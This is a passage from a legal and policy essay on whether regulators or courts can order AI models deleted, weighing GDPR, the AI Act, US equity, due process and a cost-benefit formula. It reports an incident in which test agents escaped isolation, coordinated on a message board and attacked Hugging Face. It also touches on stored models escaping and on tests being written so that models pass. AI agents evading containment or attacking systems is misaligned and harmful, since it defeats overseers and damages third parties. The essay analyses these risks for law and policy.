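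A permanent ban on processing could have much the same effect as an erasure order. The GDPR counts storage as processing, so a developer under a complete ban could not lawfully keep weights that contain personal data. An authority that wanted only a shutdown would have to exempt storage from the ban.

As of December 2026, no European authority appears to have ordered the erasure of a whole general-purpose model. In 2023 Italy's authority temporarily restricted the use of Italian ChatGPT users' data, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after making changes. In 2024 Ireland's authority went to court over the use of public posts on X to train the Grok models, and X agreed to stop using European users' posts. Neither case ended with an order to destroy the weights. Complying with the AI Act would not be a defence in a future case, because the Omnibus leaves authorities' powers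 under the GDPR intact.

### One dangerous model under three laws

Suppose the company behind the hospital-hacking model releases it across the EU through its own chatbot. The company licensed all its training text, but some of that text came from an online patient forum and included names and phone numbers. The AI Office tests the model, finds that it can break into hospital networks in several countries, and judges the risk serious.

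The AI Act's rules on models fit this case best. The model is among the most capable available, and an attack on hospitals is reasonably foreseeable, so the Commission has grounds for a "serious and substantiated concern". It could first ask for a classifier that blocks hacking requests, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5. If the classifier failed, the Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model, which would cut off European customers. The company would still have the weights and could probably keep selling the service outside the EU.

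The definition of "serious risk" in product safety law suits this case well, because it covers any risk that requires rapid intervention, "including cases where the effects of the risk are not immediate". Nobody would have to prove that an attack was near. But the usual remedy under the regulation is to withdraw, recall or prohibit the product. Destruction appears only in the general list in Article 16, and to use that list the AI Office would need to show that the chatbot breaches the AI Act. It would struggle to do so, even though most people would consider the model dangerous. The company did not design the chatbot for a high-risk use, it tells users that they are talking to a machine, and helping someone to hack a hospital is not one of the Act's prohibited practices.

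Under the GDPR, a data protection authority would examine whether the model can be made to output a patient's telephone number and whether the company had a lawful basis for training on the forum. A licence from the forum's owner does not by itself provide a lawful basis, because the data concerns the patients. If the training was unlawful and the numbers can be extracted, the authority could consider ordering the model's erasure, but it would have to judge whether erasure was proportionate to the harm to the patients' privacy. The model's hacking ability, and the danger it poses to hospitals, would be irrelevant.

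The company would offer to retrain the model without the forum posts, and under the EDPB's opinion the authority could accept that as a reason not to order deletion. If the authority ordered deletion anyway, the company could still train a replacement on the remaining text. Either way, the new model would no longer contain the patients' telephone numbers, but it would probably be just as good at breaking into hospital computer systems.

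## Whether deletion is proportionate

A European authority that ordered the hospital model deleted because it could reveal a few patients' telephone numbers would have to show that the order was proportionate. An American judge would face a similar question under equity, the flexible body of law that governs injunctions. The two approaches overlap considerably but have different starting points, and the difference matters when the remedy is irreversible.

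### The European test

When somebody challenges a restrictive measure, European courts usually work through four steps. The measure is unlawful if it fails any of them.

1. It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the protection of personal data.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the aim.
3. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
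4. Its costs must not be out of proportion to what it achieves.

The EU's Court of Justice used much the same test in 1990, when it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The court gave the legislature wide discretion and would have struck down the ban only if it had been manifestly inappropriate. Courts would probably look more closely at a regulator's order that one company destroy one model than at a general rule made by a legislature.

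Whether deletion is proportionate depends heavily on how the authority describes its aim. If the aim is that a certain file should no longer exist, deletion automatically passes the necessity step, because nothing else makes a file stop existing. A court should therefore require the authority to define its aim by the harm it wants to address. For the bird app, that is the harm to the people whose private photographs the firm took. The app never reproduces their photographs, so destroying it would do little for them, and the order might already fail at the suitability step. The authority could answer that it wants to deter other firms. Deletion could serve that aim, but so could a fine, so the authority would have to explain why a fine was not enough.

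For the hospital model, the aim is legitimate, and deletion is suitable as long as nobody else has a copy. The dispute would be about necessity, particularly the words "equally well". A stored file might be stolen, so a government could argue that storage never protects the public quite as well as destruction. If the court accepts this, almost any deletion order passes the third step, and the court has to decide the case at the fourth step by weighing the remaining risk of storage against the value of the model.

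### The American test

In *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 patent case, the Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff must show to get a permanent injunction:

1. The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money cannot adequately compensate for it.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order.
4. The order would not harm the public interest.

American courts have no separate necessity step, but they reach a similar result through a rule, which Wilf-Townsend quotes, that relief should be "no broader than necessary to cure the effects of the harm".

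The photographers in the bird case would probably lose on the first two points, because the firm could pay them for the pictures. A state that sued over the hospital model would do better there, since money can't undo a patient's death. But the state would be suing over an injury that has not happened yet. Perez points to *Winter*, a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court held that a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough for a preliminary injunction. Deletion makes no sense as preliminary relief, which is supposed to keep things as they are until the trial, but it would be odd for a court to accept weaker evidence before destroying something permanently. So the state would need to show that somebody was likely to steal or restart the model after a shutdown, not just that the model can attack hospitals.

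Congress could exempt an AI regulator from proving irreparable injury, as it has exempted the FTC. Even then, the regulator would need evidence about the particular model. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court in *Hornbeck v. Salazar* blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A rule that required the deletion of every model above some computing threshold would be open to the same objection.

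*Hornbeck* is also evidence that a temporary halt can do harm. As Perez recounts, the department withdrew its order and issued another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The company that owns a model may not survive a shutdown, even though the weights are preserved, and a court that treats a long shutdown as the mild option should also take that risk into account.

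An American judge can also count deliberate lawbreaking against the developer, whereas the European steps concern aims and effects and don't consider fault separately. Counting fault makes some deletion orders easier to justify in data cases, but it helps little when a careful company's model turns out to be dangerous.

### Gains that the wrong did not cause

Supporters of data-based deletion say it stops wrongdoers from keeping their gains. Wilf-Townsend accepts that principle but argues that the FTC's usual wording violates it. He starts from the *Restatement*, a standard summary of American law, which sets disgorgement at "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong". The claimant must provide evidence for at least a reasonable estimate of that profit, and profits too remote from the wrong do not count. According to Verret, in *Disgorgement Accounting After Liu v. SEC in Securities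 Enforcement Cases*, the Supreme Court's *Liu* decision similarly limited the SEC, which regulates financial markets, to a defendant's net profits.

He next argues that deletion ignores this limit, because an order that covers models built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data applies no matter how little the data contributed. In the earlier example, Shakespeare's works make up only about 0.000009% of GPT-4's reported training data.

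This figure measures the amount of text, not how much the model gained from it. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality material, such as professional journalism and edited books. They are probably right, but their point does not make deletion proportionate in this example. Even if every token of Shakespeare were worth ten thousand times as much as the average token, the plays would account for less than 0.1% of the model's value.

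The reply is much stronger when many owners sue together. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that 40 million books contain about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 120,000 per book. A suit covering 500,000 books would then involve 60 billion tokens, nearly 0.5% of GPT-4's training data. If book tokens were worth twenty times the average, those books would have supplied about 9% of the model's value. That is well under half, but it isn't negligible.

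Wilf-Townsend's view of such cases has become more cautious. *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024) gave the New York Times suit against OpenAI as an example where deletion would probably be disproportionate. The full article, a year later, allows that deletion might be justified if a developer infringed copyright across huge portions of its training data.

Utsunomiya and colleagues also propose that a court could measure the gain as the amount the developer saved by not paying for the data, rather than as the share of the model's value that came from the data. This is easier to calculate, because markets for training data now exist. But it seems to undermine the case for deletion. If a licence would have cost $10 million, the developer gained $10 million and can hand over that sum without destroying anything. Utsunomiya and colleagues would answer that a company has no reason to buy a licence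 if it pays only the licence fee when caught. That is a good reason to charge more than the fee, but not necessarily to delete the model.

Margot Kaminski's objection in Jotwell is harder to answer. She argues that any inquiry into value brings back the disputes deletion was meant to avoid. Wilf-Townsend thinks that a rough estimate will often do. A court doesn't need an exact figure to see that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* contributes very little to GPT-4, or that the Facebook data was central to Cambridge Analytica's algorithm. He admits that cases between these extremes are difficult. A company might take a large, lawfully trained model and train it further on a small set of stolen medical records. Nearly all the training data would be lawful, but the product would be worthless to hospitals without the stolen records. Expert witnesses could argue about that model for months.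 Frazier and Lee discuss training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples influenced a model. Better methods would shorten these disputes, though the parties could still disagree about what the influence was worth.

### Too much deterrence and too much leverage

Wilf-Townsend concludes from these premises that deletion can deter too much. Taken literally, the FTC's wording would allow the deletion of OpenAI's main products over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post. Developers cannot trace the origin of every item among trillions of tokens, so under such a rule they might reasonably decide not to build large models.

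Defenders of harsh penalties reasonably point out that authorities do not catch every offender. If they catch one in ten, a fine has to be ten times the harm to deter properly. But that reasoning supports a penalty that rises with the harm, and the cost of deletion is unrelated to the harm. For a violation that did $10,000 of damage, the fine would be $100,000. Destroying a model that cost as much to train as Grok 4 would cost $490 million, or 49,000 times the damage.

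Deletion also gives plaintiffs leverage in settlement talks. Suppose a blogger has lost $1,000 and there is a 1% chance that a court will order the same $490 million model destroyed. A developer that considers only its expected loss would pay up to $4.9 million to settle. Wilf-Townsend compares this to a tax on the developer's continued existence, which anyone with a claim over training data could impose. An agency might decide not to seek deletion when it would be excessive, but a private plaintiff has little reason to show the same restraint.

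The size of this problem depends almost entirely on the 1% chance of deletion. A judge who applied the four-part test properly would almost never order a general-purpose model destroyed over one blog post. If the chance were one in 100,000, the developer would pay at most $4,900. Wilf-Townsend's warning is therefore strongest while no court has ruled on deletion and nobody can estimate the odds. A few well-reasoned refusals to order deletion would remove much of the leverage while keeping the remedy available.

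Some supporters think the harshness of deletion is useful, since fines have often failed to change the behaviour of large technology companies. The deterrence argument from the FTC's data orders has some force here, but mainly against a company that built its business on the violation. If a company only overlooked a few documents, the threat of deletion mostly adds a risk it can do little to reduce.

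### Fault, hardship and alternatives

Wilf-Townsend wants to keep deletion but make courts justify it. A judge would first estimate roughly how much the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If the data supplied most of the value, deletion would usually be proportionate.

Even then, the model might not be deleted in a private lawsuit, because the developer could pay the plaintiff not to enforce the order. The developer would do so if keeping the model was worth more to it than deletion was worth to the plaintiff. A public agency can't easily make that bargain, because it would be selling permission to profit from breaking the law, and it doesn't know what the victims would accept. Wilf-Townsend concludes that agencies should take extra care before destroying something valuable.

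If the unlawful data supplied only a little of the model's value, the judge would turn to the developer's fault. Wilf-Townsend's example of serious fault is Amazon. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered repeatedly over several years that it was failing to delete Alexa users' location data when they asked, and each time did not fix the problem. An innocent developer, by contrast, might have relied on a supplier's false assurance that everything in a dataset it bought was lawful. Wilf-Townsend would count both innocence and mere negligence against deletion. The allowance for negligence seems too generous, because if not knowing protects a company from losing its model, the company has a reason not to look closely at its data. A court could avoid this by treating a deliberate failure to check as seriously as knowledge that the data was unlawful.

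The judge would also compare hardships. Wilf-Townsend draws on cases about buildings that extend over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often order the owner to remove the part that crosses, but usually let it stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive, and the builder didn't know they were crossing the boundary. The neighbour then gets money for the strip of land. Similarly, someone who mistakenly takes another person's timber and makes something valuable from it can often keep the object and pay for the wood.

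On this comparison, the owner of a large language model has a stronger case against deletion than the owner of the bird app. Retraining a frontier model without a few documents could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while retraining a small image classifier without two thousand pictures might be quite cheap. A judge could give the bird firm three months to train a clean replacement before deleting the old model, and the firm's customers might never notice. Deletion is least harsh when the model is easiest to replace, but it then also takes little from the wrongdoer.

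A small amount of data can justify deletion if it does enough damage. Suppose a model reveals a woman's secret address whenever a stranger asks the right question, and no filter reliably stops it. The address may be a trillionth of the training data, but its share of the model's value doesn't matter, because the harm continues for as long as people can use the model. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the balance can favour the plaintiff in such a case. He also notes that judges give the plaintiff's side slightly more weight because the defendant broke the law.

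Before ordering deletion, the judge would have to consider alternatives such as filters, further training or machine unlearning. None is fully reliable, and a judge who chooses one may have to supervise it for years with help from experts who disagree. Wilf-Townsend concedes that deletion might sometimes be preferable just because it is easier to administer. That advantage is smaller than it seems because, as Perez observes, an outsider cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted every copy.

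*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes more graduated remedies for models built on infringing material. Some models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and if the infringement affects only some of them, a court could disable those until the developer rebuilds them. It could also order a royalty on future use, or ban the use of the model for the extra time that lawful development would have taken. If licensing the data would have delayed the developer by eight months, the ban would last eight months. The court would order destruction only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement, or a violation that nobody can separate from the rest of the model.

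A temporary ban of the right length cancels the head start that Utsunomiya and colleagues worry a company keeps after it deletes the data. That head start is the best argument for extending the remedy to the model, and the ban removes it by requiring the company only to shut the model down, not destroy it. Deletion adds something only if keeping the weights is itself unlawful, so the case for it depends largely on their more controversial claim that the weights are an infringing copy.

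### Innocent companies and absent culprits

Wilf-Townsend's test is mainly about the company whose model the court might destroy. As the OkCupid case showed, that company may not be the one that broke the law. Christina Lee further objects, in Kaminski's summary, that deletion can harm other businesses that have done nothing wrong.

Suppose a data broker illegally copies scans from a chain of clinics and sells them to a developer, who believes the broker has permission. The developer trains a general medical model. Twenty other companies adapt it, one to detect fractures, another to schedule appointments. If a court orders the developer to delete the model and everything derived from it, all twenty-one companies lose their products, including the scheduling company, whose customers never use a scan. The broker, which may never have had a model to delete, keeps the money from the sale unless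 somebody sues it separately.

One reply is that innocence does not always protect people who receive something unlawful. A person who unknowingly buys a stolen car normally has to give it back and try to recover the price from the seller. The twenty companies could likewise claim against the developer, and the developer against the broker. The companies would also ask harder questions before buying in future. But the car buyer bears the loss so that the owner can have the car back, and deleting a model returns nothing to the victim.

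Jeremy Straub made a broader version of this objection in a 2023 Lawfare article, arguing that deletion punishes society by throwing away valuable data and technical progress. He proposed publishing the wrongfully obtained data instead, so that the offender loses its advantage and everyone else can benefit. This might work for data that was merely expensive to collect. But publishing the clinics' scans would violate the patients' privacy again, and much more seriously, and publishing a model because it was dangerous would be absurd.

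A court can consider the twenty companies under the public-interest factor or, in Europe, at the balancing step. It could exempt derivatives that cannot reveal the scans, or delay the order until the companies have moved to another model. Lee's objection therefore doesn't rule out deletion, but a judge who looks only at the plaintiff and the developer will underestimate the harm the order would do.

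When the reason for acting is danger, the objection applies to any measure that makes the model unavailable, including a shutdown, which also disables the scheduling product. Deletion makes that harm permanent, because the companies lose the chance that the model will return after a repair.

### What deletion adds to a secure shutdown

The arguments about gains hardly matter for the hospital-hacking model, since its developer broke no law to train it. A shutdown would stop the public from using the model, so the government has to point to a danger that remains while the weights are in storage to justify deletion.

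If a model is shut down but not deleted, thieves might copy the weights, the developer might restart the model under commercial pressure, and staff might keep using it internally, which outsiders would find hard to notice.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence that internal use of a model can be dangerous. According to Perez, OpenAI was running an internal test with reduced safeguards. It had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and set up a message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. A shutdown order that permits safety research would leave some of this danger in place.

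The risk that a stored model will be stolen or restarted is harder to estimate, but it grows with time. If there is a 1% chance each year that the model gets out, the chance is nearly 10% over ten years and about 18% over twenty. A company may also guard the weights less carefully once regulators and journalists lose interest.

Perez describes a railway disaster that shows what can happen when people stop something dangerous but do not secure it. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes. Air brakes held the train until firefighters, who had come to put out a fire in the locomotive, switched off the power that supplied the brakes. Everyone involved had thought of the train as stopped, but it rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

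The government's response supports the other side of the argument. Canada kept its oil trains but required railways to lock the cabs of unattended locomotives and remove the lever that sets their direction. It also prohibited railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on main track while it was attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator likewise grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause, and allowed them back in November 2020, subject to specified repairs. If a regulator can secure a dangerous thing and perhaps repair it, destruction fails the necessity step.

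Supporters of deletion can fairly object that a model is riskier to store than a machine such as an airliner. A thief can copy the model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. But the government could order the developer to move the weights to much better-guarded storage, and to justify deletion it would have to explain why that was not enough.

Distrust of the developer is also a weaker argument for deletion than it first appears, because a company that would secretly restart a stored model could also secretly keep a copy of one it had sworn to delete. Deletion works best when the company would obey the order but cannot keep thieves out, since a later thief would find no weights to steal. But such a company is also the most likely to cooperate if the government sends in better security. The case for deletion is therefore strongest where the developer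 is honest and the likely thieves, perhaps a foreign intelligence service, are so capable that no available custodian could stop them.

### A worked comparison

A simple formula helps to show which facts would matter. Deletion is better than storage if

p · q · e · H > r · V

The left side is the expected harm that deletion prevents. H is the cost of the harm if a dangerous model gets loose, p is the chance that this model is dangerous, and q is the chance that a stored copy gets out or somebody restarts it. The share of this risk that deletion removes is e, which is less than 1 because there may be hidden copies and the developer might train a similar model again. The right side is the expected loss from deletion, where V is the value of the model and r is the chance that someone could have safely restored it.

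Take p = 0.27, the chance that a model flagged by the imperfect test in the earlier example was really dangerous. Let e be 0.5, H $100 billion, r 0.7 and V $1 billion. All these figures are illustrative. The expected loss from deletion is 0.7 × $1 billion = $700 million. If q is 1%, the expected benefit is

0.27 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $135 million,

so storage is clearly better. If q is 10%, the benefit is $1.35 billion and deletion is better. The two sides are equal when q is about 5.2%. With a 1% chance of escape each year, the total would pass that point in the sixth year of storage.

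Better evidence of danger changes both sides. Suppose that further testing eventually clears 90% of the safe models that the first test had flagged, and that developers manage to repair one dangerous model in six. With p at 0.27, this gives

r = 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 1/6 ≈ 0.70.

If the model also fails a second, independent test, p rises to 0.87, and by the same calculation r falls to about 0.26.

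| Chance the danger is real (p) | Chance of escape or restart (q) | Expected harm prevented | Expected value lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1% | $135 million | $700 million | Storage |
| 0.27 | 10% | $1.35 billion | $700 million | Deletion |
| 0.87 | 1% | $435 million | $260 million | Deletion |

A second test can therefore reverse the answer even if storage is fairly secure, which counts against ordering deletion early. A government that shuts the model down and keeps testing it will either find reasons to restore it, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026, or end up with a much stronger case for deleting it.

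The formula compares only two options, but the necessity step requires a court to look for others. Suppose q is 10% in the developer's own storage, and the government can reduce it to 1% by spending $50 million on better protection. Protected storage then costs $185 million, made up of the $50 million and $135 million in remaining risk that deletion would have removed. This is far less than the $700 million expected loss from deletion, even though deletion looked like the right choice in the second row of the table.

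### What the formula leaves out

The main practical problem is that nobody can measure q. One expert could plausibly tell a judge that the chance of theft is 1% and another that it is 10%, and in the example those estimates lead to opposite orders. Who bears the burden of proof could easily matter more than any of the numbers.

The formula also departs from the legal tests. At p = 0.27 and q = 10%, it favours deletion even though the chance that the model is dangerous and gets out is only 2.7%. A court that requires a likely injury would refuse the order. An economist might call that a mistake, since people insure against smaller risks, but a developer could reply that the state should not destroy valuable property over something that will probably never happen. A legislature that wanted the lower standard would have to say so clearly.

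The formula also does not account for who bears the gains and losses, although a careful developer might lose $1 billion to protect other people and get nothing in return. It gives no value to what researchers could learn from a stored model about how the danger arose. It also assumes that the law does not change how developers behave. If a bad test result can lead to a model's deletion, the company has a reason to test less, or to write tests that the model will pass. Dangerous models could then go undetected more often, which would count against deletion even where the formula favours it.

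The calculation works less well for the worst harms. If the model could help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people, H is $10 trillion at $10 million a life. With the other figures from the first row of the table, deletion is then better whenever q exceeds about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. Probably no custodian could prove that a storage system was that safe. Many people would also object to treating a million deaths as just a large financial loss. For human extinction, no finite dollar value seems right, and an infinite one would justify destroying any model with any chance of causing it.

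Supporters of deletion can reasonably argue that this is why ordinary cost-benefit analysis should not decide such cases. A society can survive the loss of almost any model, but there are harms from which it could not recover. Opponents can reply that the same argument applies to deletion. A powerful model might help to develop a vaccine or find a flaw before an attacker does, so destroying it also carries some tiny chance of catastrophe, and two infinite harms cannot be compared. Requiring the state to prove some minimum p and q before anyone argues about the size of H could avoid this stalemate.

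## Hearings, courts and compensation

Requiring the state to prove some minimum danger only helps if somebody independent checks the proof before the model is deleted. American courts have faced a similar problem since the nineteenth century, because officials sometimes destroy property they think dangerous before its owner can object. The courts have often allowed this, but mostly for cheap property that would have been expensive to guard until a hearing.

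### Nets, poultry and cedar trees

In the 1880s New York banned most net fishing in part of Lake Ontario and declared illegal nets a public nuisance. Anyone could destroy them on the spot, and game officers had a duty to do so. An officer named Steele destroyed fifteen nets, and the fishermen sued him for their value. In *Lawton v. Steele* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law over three dissents. It held that a state could interfere with property if the public interest required it and the means were reasonably necessary and "not unduly oppressive upon individuals". The nets were worth about $15 each, less than the cost of a court case over one of them. But the Court thought it would be "a dangerous power" to let an officer destroy property of great value, such as a smuggler's ship, without going to a judge first. Owners who had obeyed the law could still sue afterwards, and the officer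 would have to prove that the nets were illegal. Chief Justice Melville Fuller, dissenting, argued that the state could have fully protected the public by removing the nets and keeping them.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). City inspectors had demanded that a warehouse hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they planned to destroy as unfit to eat. The company refused, saying the meat was sound and would keep for three months in cold storage, long enough for a hearing, and that destroying it would also destroy the evidence of its condition. The Court ruled that the city did not have to hold a hearing first. It reasoned that guarding the poultry in the meantime would cost money and might not work, and that the legislature had wide discretion to decide what counted as an emergency. The owner could sue later, and the inspectors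 would lose unless they convinced a jury that the food had been bad.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that made landowners bear the loss of their trees. Cedar rust, a fungus, lives on red cedars without reducing their value but ruins nearby apple trees. Under a Virginia law, the state entomologist ordered several owners to cut down a large number of ornamental cedars. A county court heard evidence, upheld the order and allowed the owners $100 for the cost of removal. They could keep the timber but got nothing for the standing trees or the fall in the value of their land. The Supreme Court accepted that felling was the only practicable way to save the orchards. It reasoned that Virginia had to choose between the cedars and the apple trees, because doing nothing would have sacrificed the apple trees. *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel,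 2004) describes the ruling as approving destruction without compensation.

### How far these cases apply to a model

A developer's best argument comes from *Lawton*. If the hospital-hacking model from earlier sections cost as much to train as Grok 4, it cost more than 30 million times as much as one of the nets, so it belongs in the same category as the smuggler's ship. The Court also said that the state could destroy cards and dice used for illegal gambling, but could not tear down a house just because somebody had used it illegally, since others could readily use it for lawful purposes. A general-purpose model is closer to the house than to the cards and dice, because people can readily use it lawfully too.

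The Chicago case is more awkward for developers, because the warehouse argued, as a developer would today, that the property was in storage and could wait. The Court's worry about guards also applies fairly well to model weights, which a thief can copy without anyone noticing. But guarding a few barrels of poultry for months might have cost more than the poultry was worth. In the previous section's worked example, better protection for a stored model cost $50 million, about a tenth of the cost of training Grok 4.

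The loss of evidence is also more serious for a model, because nobody could retest it to check the first results for mistakes. The Court required officials to prove their case afterwards, so that missing evidence would count against them. This protects the owner only if they can collect damages. The jury awarded the fishermen $216 before higher courts ruled for Steele. No official could pay $490 million, and modern immunity rules would probably block a claim against an official personally anyway. A later lawsuit would therefore protect a developer only if a statute made the Treasury pay.

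*Miller* does little to support deletion before a hearing, because the cedar owners had a hearing before they had to fell anything. Virginia also had no way to protect the orchards short of felling the trees. A government that can shut a model down can protect the hospitals without deleting it, unless nobody can store the weights securely. In that case, the comparison with *Miller* is much closer, and leaving the model alone would be a choice to put the hospitals at risk.

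The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. *Miller* suggests that a developer whose model actually endangers the public may get nothing, even if the developer did nothing wrong. Later rulings have favored some owners. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it takes a share of growers' raisins. That rule would probably apply if the government seized a model for its own use. It is less clear that the rule would apply if the government destroyed a model to prevent harm, so a developer could not count on payment in that case.

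### What a fair hearing requires

To decide what kind of hearing an owner must get, and when, courts now usually weigh three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much better safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

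Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he should have had a full hearing first. The Court disagreed, even though he might have to wait more than a year for a final decision. It reasoned that he would receive back payments if he won and that most such cases depended on routine medical reports.

Deletion looks very different on all three factors. The developer may permanently lose property worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence is not routine, and even METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. In the invented testing example, almost three in four flagged models were safe, so a hearing could prevent many mistakes. Once the model is off, the government gains little by skipping the hearing. The Court also wrote that it had consistently required some form of hearing before the final loss of a property interest, and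 deletion would be a final loss.

A shutdown is easier than a deletion to justify without a prior hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt surface coal mining at once if it put the public in imminent danger. One company had suffered significant losses before officials overturned three such orders against it on appeal. A lower court thought this showed that the law was too subjective, but the Supreme Court thought it showed that the review worked. The same review would fail if a court reversed a deletion order after the company had obeyed it, because the model would already be gone.

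The mining law also defines imminence, which SB 1047 did not. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before somebody can correct it. Under that definition, shutting down the hospital model and securing its weights ends the emergency. The danger that justified the shutdown then cannot justify deletion without a hearing, unless somebody is likely to steal or restart the model before a court can hear the case.

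### Emergency powers in other industries

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to sue in a federal district court to use the U.S. Code's provisions on imminently hazardous products. It must show an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The judge can then order warnings, repairs, refunds or a recall, and the Commission can also ask for the product's seizure and condemnation. Under another part of the U.S. Code, the Environmental Protection Agency also has to go to court to seize an imminently hazardous chemical.

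Food inspectors can detain suspect food without first going to court, but it can't be destroyed until a court orders it. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §334*, an online summary of the statute, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officers can hold the food for up to 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs longer to start a case. A senior official must approve the detention. If the owner appeals, the agency must decide within five days or the detention ends. An FDA procedures manual archived in 2008 requires a hearing within two days. Under the U.S. Code, the owner can obtain a sample of seized goods before the trial, along with any analysis behind the government's case. Federal food law therefore gives owners much of what the Chicago warehouse asked for in 1908.

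Mine inspectors have a stronger power. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to remove everyone except certain exempt people from the affected area. The operator has 30 days to ask a review commission for a hearing. But neither the commission nor a court can suspend the order in the meantime, as PolicyRisk's *Title 30, §817* explains. Whatever the review decides, the operator must pay the miners whose shift the order interrupted, under the U.S. Code's *Entitlement of miners to full compensation*. This is hard on an operator who did nothing wrong, but the order doesn't destroy the mine.

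| Power | Who acts first? | When does review come? | What happens to the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous consumer products | A court, at the agency's request | Before the court's order | Recall, repair or refund; seizure and condemnation if the court orders it |
| Suspect food | An FDA officer, with senior approval | Within five days of an appeal; a court decides on destruction | The FDA holds it for up to 30 days while it prepares a case |
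| Dangerous mines | An inspector | After the order, which stays in force | People leave; the mine remains |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After the order, which stays in force | The model can be stopped; the company keeps the weights |

None of these laws lets an official destroy valuable property before having to defend the decision. Officials can act alone to hold food or evacuate a mine because the food can later be released or the mine reopened.

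### Who should give the order

An agency's main advantage over a court is speed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline on a Friday evening without first explaining jailbreaks to a judge. An agency can also employ its own testers and follow intelligence about who might try to steal a model. Courts can hear urgent applications and protect secret evidence, but a judge without technical training may rely heavily on whichever expert explains the tests more clearly.

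Deletion is much less urgent once the model is off. An agency has a serious weakness as the final judge of danger, because the officials who raised the alarm would be deciding whether their own tests were good enough. They would also be publicly blamed if they spared a model that later helped someone attack hospitals, but probably nobody would ever find out if they destroyed a harmless one.

An agency should therefore be able to order a short shutdown on its own, but deletion should require a court's approval. Requiring court approval even for a short shutdown, as Anthropic proposed to California, protects developers better, but it could delay the shutdown by hours when an attack is already under way.

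A judge should have to make findings about the model's danger and the alternatives to deletion, even when both sides want the same order. Otherwise, the judge could approve the order without anyone testing the evidence. A developer might settle, as most companies did with the FTC, and agree to delete a model it believed was safe.

### The Kill Switch Act's timetable

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would be unsafe if Congress simply added deletion to its list of emergency orders and removed the duty to keep the weights. The bill requires a company to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out an order. Erasing the files might take only hours, but the Secretary might not answer a petition until the seventh day, and the petition would not suspend the order. A later appeal to a court would be of little use to a company that had already deleted the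 model.

Even if a company had ten days to comply, as Cambridge Analytica did, it would have little time to challenge the order. If it petitioned at the end of the second day and the Secretary refused five days later, it would have three days left to persuade a court to suspend the order. If it kept the weights anyway, fines of up to $20 million a day could exceed the cost of training Grok 4 within 25 days.

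The bill requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the Secretary imposes one of these fines, but not before an emergency order. Omitting these steps is reasonable for an order that only stops a model. If the same procedure covered deletion, the company would have a right to be heard before paying $20 million, but not before losing a model that cost $490 million.

Copying a rule from food law could improve the bill. If the FDA misses its five-day deadline, the detention ends, whereas under the bill the Secretary's silence counts as a refusal. The food rule would encourage a prompt answer about a shutdown, but it would not make deletion safe, because the company could already have destroyed the weights by the fifth day.

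### Free speech

A developer might also argue that a model is expression as well as property. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and people use language models to write and find information. Deleting a model because some of its answers are dangerous could resemble destroying a printing press because someone used it to print an unlawful pamphlet.

This would affect the timing of the hearing. In *Hodel*, the Court repeated an older rule that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned". Expressive material has stronger protection. In *Lawton*, the Court listed obscene books among the things officials could destroy on the spot, but in *A Quantity of Copies of Books v. Kansas* (1964), it overturned the seizure of a stock of novels because there had been no prior hearing on whether they were obscene.

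The government could reply that hardly anyone reads weights, and that it wants to stop the model from breaking into computers, whatever opinions the model expresses. That is a good answer if the model carries out attacks itself. It is less convincing if the danger is that the model explains how to build a weapon, because the government is then objecting to the content of text. Courts allow some restrictions on speech to prevent serious harm, but they expect narrow ones, so the government would have to explain why a filter or a shutdown was not enough. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, and a deletion case could easily force them to decide.

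### Political and retaliatory use

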